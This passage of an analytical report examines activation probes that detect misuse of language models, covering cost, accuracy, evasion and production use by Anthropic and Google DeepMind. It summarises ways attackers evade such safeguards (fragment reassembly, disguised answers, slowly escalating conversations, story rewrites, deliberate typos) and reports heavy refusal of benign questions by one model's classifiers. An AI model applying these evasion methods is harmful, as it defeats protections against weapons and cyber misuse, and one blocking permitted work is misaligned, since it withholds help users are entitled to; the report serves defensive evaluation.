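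To meet an exact budget, the system may have to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a request until it gets the more favourable pair. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, so a developer who cares most about accuracy can avoid the problem.

### Why the published savings differ

The reported savings range from twofold to a hundredfold, each measured against its own baseline. The last column of the table below gives the escalation rate that the researchers reported or, where marked "implied", the rate that the cost formula requires if the probe takes almost no compute.

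| Saving | Compared with running this on everything | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times (Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) | A classifier as large as the protected model | Under 10%, implied |
| 100 times, static test (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) | A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1%, implied |
| About 8 times, live traffic (same paper) | The cascade of two external classifiers | 5.5% |
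| About 40 times, live traffic (same paper) | An older classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.5% |
| About 50 times (Kramár and colleagues) | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% or about 3% |
| 2 to 3 times (McKenzie and colleagues) | Various fine-tuned or prompted models | 40% in one example |

The tenfold saving from 2025 is smaller than the later ones, and its baseline was very compute-intensive. A classifier as large as the protected model doubles the compute, so a tenfold saving could still leave an overhead of nearly 10%. The researchers calculated the saving using their illustrative costs, on a test set whose harmless half contained many prompts that merely sound dangerous, so ordinary traffic should trigger fewer escalations.

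The hundredfold saving comes from a static test, which uses attacks collected beforehand. On live traffic, Anthropic let its probe escalate 5.5% of exchanges instead of about 1%, an roughly 18-fold saving compared with running the same kind of classifier on every exchange. This is probably the fairest single figure for the probe's practical contribution, because the classifier is the same in both cases.

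The fortyfold saving includes improvements unrelated to probes. It is roughly the product of a 5.4-fold reduction from replacing the old classifier with the cascade of external classifiers and an eightfold reduction from replacing that cascade's first stage with a probe. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline account for much of the first reduction. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated larger classifier alone.

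Anthropic also says this system adds about 1% to compute, which is consistent with the fortyfold figure, although the two use different baselines. Its first-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model. If that overhead is set at 100, the older exchange classifier's overhead is 150 and that of the system with the probe is 3.5. The exchange classifier's overhead is therefore about 43 times as large (150 / 3.5), hence "40 times". The system with the probe adds about 0.8% to the protected model's compute (3.5% of 23.7%), hence "about 1%".

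This reconciliation is approximate because the 23.7% comes from the original system, while the baseline of 100 is Anthropic's later reimplementation of it. The 1% also depends on how much compute the protected model uses. Anthropic gives that figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, although it measured the escalation rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a protected model that used one-fifth as much compute, the same classifier work would add 5%.

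Google DeepMind's numbers are harder to reconcile. Kramár and colleagues report that their cascade makes fewer weighted errors than prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, while deferring 8% of queries to it. By the formula, deferring 8% should cut the cost only about 12-fold. An appendix gives the deferral rate at the same setting as about 3%, which would cut the cost about 33-fold. A 50-fold cut would require deferring only 2%. Deferred queries might be much shorter than average, but Kramár and colleagues don't say so, and shorter queries wouldn't explain the two different deferral rates. It seems safest to read the saving as between 12-fold and 50-fold.

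McKenzie and colleagues got the smallest saving because they escalated the largest share of cases. One fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did equally well whether it judged every case or only the 40% where the probe was least certain.

### Checking every token without making users wait

A probe takes so little computation that an operator can run it on every token of every exchange, including while the protected model is still writing. In the corrected Gemma example, scoring 12,000 tokens with the probe takes as much computation as scoring one token with a 4-billion-parameter classifier. Without a probe, an operator could save computation by checking only a sample of conversations or by judging each reply only once it is finished. But sampling leaves some attacks unchecked, and the user may read a finished reply before it is judged.

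Probes also reduce the computation needed to check prompts, which make up most of the text that a deployed model processes. Cunningham and colleagues chose to study prompt classifiers partly for this reason. Probes use so little computation that a separate one could check for each type of harm. A hundred all-layer probes on Gemma 3 27B would add only about 0.12% to its computation, though each would need its own training data.

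Reading a prompt's hidden states adds essentially no delay. A suffix probe or a retrained layer can delay the reply because the protected model must do more computation before the classification is ready. A small external classifier can avoid delaying the reply by running in parallel and finishing before the larger protected model does.

Probes have a clearer speed advantage on replies. A probe can score each token almost as soon as the protected model has processed it. An external classifier can start on a token only after the protected model has produced it, so its score is delayed by at least one pass through the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues derive these differences from how the systems work and give no timings.

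A cascade adds delay only when it escalates a case to the classifier. The delay is probably longest when the probe first flags something late in a long conversation, because the classifier then has to process all the earlier text.

### A new probe for every model

A probe's weights work with only one protected model, so Anthropic needed a different probe for its live test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. An external classifier can in principle guard a new model without changes because it takes text as input.

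Retraining a probe for a new model takes little computation. If each of the 70,000 prompts used to train Anthropic's 2025 probes had 1,000 tokens (a figure assumed here for illustration), the new model would process 70 million tokens to produce the hidden states. A service that handles a million requests of that length a day processes a billion tokens, so this is about 7% of one day's traffic. Fitting the probe to the hidden states adds very little.

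The developer's staff must still reset the threshold on harmless traffic, because the new probe's scores may have a different range. They also need to check that the new probe still catches old attacks. To avoid a gap in protection, they have to finish both tasks before the new model's release.

### Getting at the hidden states

The operation count doesn't include the work of moving data. Gemma 3 27B produces about 333,000 numbers per token across its layers. At two bytes each, that is about 670 kilobytes per token, or 670 megabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Sending all of this to another machine would be impractical, so the serving software has to compute the probe's score where the protected model runs and send only the score. Software built only to return text must be modified to do this.

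In training, too, Cunningham and colleagues found that moving hidden states out of the accelerators' fast memory took far longer than recomputing them. They therefore rerun the protected model during training and train several probe variants at once on the fresh hidden states. Kramár and colleagues instead recommend saving the hidden states to disk, because their probes read only one layer and there is far less to store. They can then try new probe designs on small machines that couldn't run a full Gemini model.

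During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks and undo the protection entirely. They conclude that developers must test the system from end to end.

The papers' credits suggest that fitting the probe is the smaller part of the job. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists three core contributors to probe development and fourteen people who worked on probe and classifier infrastructure. Kramár and colleagues, a team of seven, thank fifteen others for adding probes to Gemini's production systems. These counts are only a rough guide to the labour involved, because they don't measure hours and some of Anthropic's infrastructure work was for external classifiers.

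### Data, long prompts and attackers for hire

A probe needs labelled examples of each kind of misuse it is meant to catch. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers must decide in advance what to monitor and curate data for each concept, which takes substantial effort and leaves blind spots where they fail to anticipate a risk. A developer that already trains an external classifier can reuse its data, as Anthropic did, so labelling adds work mainly for developers without such data.

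Kramár and colleagues report that training an attention probe directly on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, a single layer's hidden states for one million-token prompt would take up about 11 gigabytes, so a hundred such prompts would fill more than a terabyte. The team could not fit the full dataset in its accelerators' memory, so it built a custom system to feed the data through in pieces. The 22-fold figure is the cost after the team optimised that system, which raised accelerator utilisation about fivefold.

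The compute-intensive training gave a weighted error of 2.38%, only slightly lower than the 2.64% for the selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts. A developer might accept the extra compute for one final probe, but it would be much harder to justify for each of the thousands of designs in a search like the team's AlphaEvolve run.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, may be the largest recurring cost. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system, and the company offered bounties of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues argue that automated tests can't replace red-teaming, because developers who rely on a fixed set of tests may fit their safeguards to it. External classifiers need red-teaming too, but a probe changes with each new model it protects, so developers who use probes may have to pay for red-teaming more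 often.

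## How accurate are probes, and which inputs defeat them without any special attack?

On static tests, the best probes detect misuse about as well as small or medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the job. A probe's accuracy can fall sharply when inputs differ from its training data, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Some designs fail almost completely on very long prompts. Conversations that gradually turn harmful, innocent uses of alarming words, and typing errors also cause mistakes.

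### Probes and separate classifiers on weapons questions

In their 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors of biological-weapons requests by log-space AUROC. The ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate. False positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, which matter most in deployment, take up less than 1% of that curve's width. The log-space version covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up half the width. Scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, it is

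log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ TPR(10^u) du, for u from −3 to −1

where TPR(10^u) is the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 10^u. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.02 on this scale, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary one. The researchers could have reported the catch rate at a single false positive rate, but they considered that too noisy.

By this measure, the moving-average and suffix probes, trained on the 70,000 synthetic prompts, scored between two external classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model. The retrained copy of the final layer did much better, matching the external classifier that uses 25% as much compute and coming close to a fully retrained copy of the protected model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement.

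The partly retrained classifiers did as well on the test as some fully trained classifiers that had a much lower loss on validation data. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model underneath helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a large model's hidden states contain information that transfers well to new inputs, although a simple probe may not extract all of it.

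The test included some unfamiliar attacks. Besides the 2,500 prompts from human testers, it had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions, some disguised by methods absent from the training data. However, an output classifier had decided which of the testers' prompts got a harmful answer, so the set leaves out any successful attack that this classifier missed. Those attacks may be the hardest to detect.

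The all-layer probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* missed about 1.4% of the recorded attacks. It did better than the smaller external classifier from Anthropic's earlier cascade and almost as well as the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set all three to the same false positive rate on WildChat and tested them only on exchanges from people whose work they had never used for training. An attack succeeded if a grader judged the reply harmful and the detector never flagged it.

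The paper acknowledges that the 1.4% may be too low, because a flag anywhere in the reply counted as a successful defence, even if the user could already have read something harmful. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Their false positive rates on WildChat were still equal, presumably because general conversations contain little laboratory science. A biologist might therefore get noticeably more false alarms from the probe than from the external classifiers, even if the average user didn't.

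### Gemini's errors by type of input

Anthropic cut off the exchanges in this test at 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, and on several other kinds of input missing from Anthropic's tests. Their probes check only the prompt, not the reply, for cyber misuse, which is hard to detect because attackers, security staff and programmers often ask very similar questions.

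In the long attacks, a harmful request appears before, after or among several code repositories. The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually become malicious. The known jailbreaks are short attacks modified with published tricks, such as adding a particular suffix. For the narrative rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story, and an automated grader checked that the new prompt still drew a harmful response.

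| Input | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
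| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Flash has the lowest weighted error of any detector tested, but the paper claims that one probe, a variant of the selected one, "outperforms all LLMs". That probe's weighted error is 2.50%, which is lower than that of the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%) but higher than that of both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The paper's weaker claim, that its best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro, fits the table better, particularly since the error bars are wide.

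The published weighted errors also don't match the paper's formula, which gives a missed attack a weight of 5. The individual error rates reproduce the published figures only with a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%, so Flash would still come first, by a somewhat larger margin.

Some of the rates are based on very few cases. Every false positive rate for the multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. If so, the attention probe flagged two and the selected probe flagged seven.

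These error rates are much higher than Anthropic's 1.4%, but the two studies don't show that Anthropic's probe is better. They cover different kinds of harm, and Anthropic's probe can also use the reply, where a disguised request may become obvious.

### Long prompts

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks because harmless text diluted the harmful part, while the selected probe, with its ten-token windows, missed few. Flash Lite, a small language model, also had trouble with long prompts, missing 55% of the long attacks compared with 11% of the short ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, so the design can handle long inputs if the training data include them.

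A probe can also have a low miss rate on long prompts because it flags too many of them. The moving-average probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts.

### Conversations that turn harmful slowly

In a multi-turn attack, each message may seem legitimate by itself. A user might ask how a type of malware spreads, then how antivirus programs recognise it, then how to change a particular sample to evade them. The selected probe combines scores from only ten tokens at a time, so it can detect the overall plan only if the protected model has carried the meaning of earlier messages into the hidden states of later ones.

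Training on such conversations doesn't solve the problem. The training data included synthetic multi-turn attacks and similar conversations that never became malicious, but the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks in the test. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, so it could hardly distinguish them from attacks.

Prompted Flash missed about half as many of these attacks as the selected probe, but it also flagged more harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairer comparison because its false positive rate (13.1%) is close to the probe's (11.5%). It missed 20.9% of the attacks, while the probe missed 26.3%. Most of Flash's apparent advantage may therefore come from flagging more conversations overall.

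### Jailbreak templates and stories

The selected probe missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks (2.4%) than of plain attacks (8.6%), even though Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by putting the same attacks into templates and left jailbreaks out of the probe's training data. The probe may be reacting to the templates themselves. The researchers didn't put harmless requests into the same templates, so we can't tell from their results whether the probe detects the harmful request or the template. The mean probe missed 70% of the jailbreaks, perhaps because the added text diluted the request.

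Rewriting an attack as a story removes most of its visible signs. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these rewrites, twice as many as Flash. The paper calls this test "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt, with no feedback from the detectors. An earlier version of the test revised the stories repeatedly after feedback and wasn't significantly more effective. The results therefore show how probes handle disguised requests in general, and an attacker who targeted the probe and learned from each attempt might do better.

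### Misleading words and tones

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on six datasets that looked quite different from the synthetic training data, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and records of models using software tools. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned for the task. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

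Live conversations may be even harder to classify. The researchers used GPT-4o to filter both the training and test data, so the test contains few borderline cases.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find out what misled their attention probe. When a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, the probe classed the message as high-stakes. Deleting the word "emergency" reversed the verdict. Other cues lowered the score of messages that really were high-stakes:

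- Humour sometimes made a serious request seem less so, possibly because the protected model itself misread the user's intent.
- Ethical vocabulary could hide an unethical aim, as in prompts that argued for "responsible money laundering".
- A harmless opening could cover a harmful ending, as when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary went on to ask how to harass people in the street.
- Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious, because similar wording had marked low-stakes examples in the training data.

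These tests were qualitative, so they don't show how often such errors occur in practice. But they suggest that the probe relies partly on words that usually accompany high stakes, sometimes regardless of what the user means by them.

### Do probes learn harmfulness or trigger words?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn superficial patterns, specifically trigger words and the typical phrasing of requests. They trained probes on the final layer's hidden state at the last token, using one public dataset of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets.

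The same probes often failed on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% accuracy to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Another, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.4% on AdvBench, which means it classed nearly all of the harmful requests as harmless.

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognised harm should class these altered requests as harmless, but the Llama 8B probe did so for only 20.6% of those from AdvBench. After GPT-4o rephrased them to break the original sentence patterns, the probe classed 96.0% as harmless. Since the requests were harmless in both versions, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

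The probes also flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words. On XSTest, a set of such prompts that includes "How to kill a Python process", they flagged between 40% and 80%. When asked whether prompts were harmful, the same language models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both harmless and harmful datasets, so the models could evidently make a distinction that the probes had not learned.

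Wang and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent to probing, because it persisted across layers and types of classifier. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion about probes trained on data like theirs. They trained each probe on at most 500 examples from each of two datasets, and any difference in style between the datasets separated the classes as well as harm did. The training data also lacked the "hard negatives" that Kramár and colleagues used, which would have made the probe less likely to classify text as misuse just because it contained dangerous vocabulary. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored over 95% on most of the same dataset pairs, so a detector can do very well on them without learning anything about harm.

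The probes also differ from the language models in two ways: they read hidden states, and they were trained on these datasets. The language models answered without that training, so they could not have learned the shortcuts from it. Wang and colleagues didn't fine-tune an external classifier on the same few hundred examples. If such a classifier learned the same shortcuts, the cause would be the training data, not the use of hidden states.

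### Training on many datasets

More varied training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, then repeatedly trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The usual tests, which draw training and test prompts from the same source, can hide this drop entirely. Ermellino and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe within each domain, so their high scores in finance and law don't show how a probe would handle an unfamiliar domain.

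Most of Fomin's datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right answer just by recognising where a prompt came from. To look for such shortcuts, Fomin trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and checked how much each feature's weight changed when one dataset was missing:

retention of feature j = the minimum over i of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j

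A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are in the training data. A value near 0 or below means its usefulness depends on one particular dataset. By this test, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. But *Prompted to Discriminate* reports that, by Fomin's own analysis, these shortcuts do not cause the loss of accuracy on new datasets. Standard remedies such as reweighting the training examples didn't eliminate that loss.

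Even with this loss, a probe may be better than the alternatives. At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probes outperformed Meta's text classifiers PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, and a prompted Llama model, on attacks hidden in documents or tool outputs. For an operator choosing between imperfect detectors, this comparison matters more than whether the probe has learned a pure concept of harm.

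*Prompted to Discriminate* offers a partial remedy and a partial reply to Wang and colleagues. It tested suffix probes on three models, adding an instruction to classify the user's message, and held out one dataset at a time, as Fomin had done. The instruction raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points, and for Llama on HarmBench from 81 to 91 out of 100.

The instruction worked about equally well on Llama and Gemma whether it named the classes "malicious" and "benign" or just "A" and "B", though the meaningful names helped at strict thresholds. The gain therefore doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But the probe may still be reacting to the words in the user's own message, which the experiment left unchanged, and the researchers don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself.

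On Gemma, they found that the instruction made the directions separating malicious from harmless prompts more similar across datasets, which likely explains the improvement. When a probe was tested on a dataset left out of its training, the instruction raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. This suggests that some failures on new datasets come from where the probe reads the model, and a developer may be able to fix those without more training data.

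### Typing errors

A few typing errors can also mislead a probe that reads only one token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. They then added small errors to the test messages, such as a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or a full stop in place of a question mark. The errors changed an average of 3.3 characters, mostly near the end of the message, and reduced the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell by only about half a point, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would barely notice the change.

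A typing error rotates the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that rotation remains about ten tokens later. A probe on the last token is therefore vulnerable to errors near the end of the message. Averaging the last 16 tokens cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9.

Errors throughout the message are harder to handle. When David and colleagues misspelled every second word, probes that used attention or maximum scores over the whole message still lost about 3.8 points, and a small neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8. They intended this as a stress test, since few people make that many errors.

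For probes that read one token, reading at the end of a short fixed suffix reduced the loss on the milder errors to 0.6 points. Training the probe on misspelled messages instead left a loss of 3.7 points. The protected model processes the suffix on a temporary branch of its computation, so the suffix doesn't affect the reply.

David and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the same errors on purpose, without access to the model. In one of their examples, misspelling every second word also got a malicious request past Llama's safety training.

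## Who runs probes in production, and what have they reported?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind run misuse probes on models that the public uses, but only Anthropic has published figures from live traffic and from people paid to break the system. Those figures come from one system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since added probes for cyber misuse but has reported much less about them.

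### How Anthropic's cascade reaches a verdict

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and testers found two ways to evade them. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question through harmless-looking text, for example as the return values of functions in a codebase, then asks the model to reassemble and answer it, so the request classifier receives only fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer. Testers got a Claude model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which appears harmless when the reply is classified without the request.

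An exchange classifier is more likely to catch both kinds of attack, because it reads the reply together with the request. When the model reassembles a question that was split into pieces, the result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic already trains its classifiers to recognise.

These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The gap is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

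The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 judges each exchange in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads Sonnet 4.5's hidden states and scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Otherwise the reply continues.
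3. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores and refuses if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the final threshold is 0 (Anthropic hasn't published the real one) and the probe gives an exchange a score of +2. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2, and the system refuses. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25, and the reply continues. The classifier can therefore prevent a refusal when the probe's score is high, but only if its own score is low enough. It can't cause a refusal when the probe scores an exchange below the first threshold, because it never receives that exchange.

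### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of those cases, or 0.05% of all traffic.

Anthropic's public announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of all production queries that were flagged, and those queries presumably include some real misuse. The false positive rate is therefore at most 0.05% and may be a little lower. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flags were correct. The figure therefore shows how few users the system would have interrupted, but not how much misuse it caught.

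The announcement also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38%. That comparison is correct but flattering, because a later version of Anthropic's original design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two designs that came between that version and the probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the system with the probe. The rates for the other systems come from their first week in production, so small differences may just reflect different users and models. The probe's main contribution here was cutting computing costs sharply while keeping refusals rare.

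### One serious break in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic tested the system by offering people bounties for getting it to answer eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against what a model without safeguards would write. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half of the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak only if it works on all eight.

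The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on one idea. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this record with those of three earlier systems and rank the system with the probe as the most robust. They give the rates without error bars, so the intervals below are calculated from their counts, assuming that testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate.

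| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
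| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The last interval overlaps all the others, and one vulnerability is far too few to establish the ranking. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the cascade without it, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

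There is somewhat better evidence that exchange classifiers in general were an improvement. The three systems that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a difference this large in favour of the newer three would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

The true uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because attempts aren't independent. A tester may spend thousands of attempts on a single approach, and one clever person can find several vulnerabilities.

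Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest vulnerability took longer to find in this system than in any other. But this system had only one vulnerability, while the oldest had thirteen, and the fastest of thirteen would tend to be quicker to find than a single one. The average for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours, slightly longer than the 30 hours for the system with a probe.

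The test conditions also changed. The systems guarded three different models, and Sonnet 4.5 may refuse more on its own than its predecessors did. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers, but they argue this only about the first two systems.

For both cascades, Anthropic raised the top bounty, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers the old ones and the grading criteria to practise with. These changes should have helped the testers, so the rates may understate how well the cascades work. But Anthropic also cut the payment for attacks that got fewer questions answered, which may have discouraged testers from developing or submitting them.

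The absence of a universal jailbreak against the system with a probe also calls for caution. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Testers in the bounty programme also found none against the cascade without a probe, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations, including the British and American government AI institutes, for testing "various versions" of the system, but don't report what those teams found against the version with the probe.

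Some published figures that seem to describe this system belong to its predecessor. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues also claim a "production-grade" defence, but they report a 5.4-fold cost reduction, a 0.036% refusal rate and over 560,000 red-teaming queries. All three figures match the cascade of two external classifiers. The abstract mentions probes only as a technique the team explored at the end.

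### Cyber probes on later Claude models

Anthropic extended its probes to cyber misuse in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The new probes read the model's activations as it writes a response, according to a post by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published with the release. Anthropic had used the model to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, and an attacker could use the same ability to break into systems.

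At launch, Anthropic's staff used these probes for detection and enforcement. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company "may" also start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and warned that this would create friction for legitimate security research. The announcement includes no error rates.

Misuse probes differ from the interpretability work in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, in which researchers examined the model's internals to study the model's own behavior rather than its users' intentions.

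The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, Anthropic monitors the partners' use with probes for three categories of activity:

- Prohibited use has almost no harmless purpose, such as developing a computer worm.
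- High-risk dual use has some legitimate purposes but could do significant harm, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).
- Dual use is often harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

A flag in any category does not stop the exchange, because the partners are trusted defenders. Blocking would be particularly unhelpful because a defender may have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and that request can look identical to an attacker's.

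Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use in June 2026. The system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as configurations of the same underlying model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the first version of the card, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

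Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers. They therefore also block some harmless and low-risk requests near the boundary. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, blocks the same risky exchanges, except that any user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, as with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses while it works on their accuracy.

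Anthropic's descriptions of the Fable safeguards don't make clear whether probes do any of this blocking, because Anthropic uses the word "classifier" for both probes and separate language models. For the Claude models, public sources describe a probe that helps decide whether to refuse weapons questions, cyber probes that only monitored when Anthropic introduced them, and cyber classifiers that block but may or may not be probes.

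Outside tests show how heavily such blocking can affect particular users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with a fallback that passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but only 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions.

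Across all of Vals AI's tests, however, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score by only about 0.2 percentage points. The 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 is also an overall average, but we can't tell from the Fable figures how unevenly the Sonnet 4.5 system's refusals are distributed.

### When the safeguard isn't running

Even an accurate safeguard protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers from blocking anything in contractors' conversations with Claude. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors,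 for example as a red-teamer.

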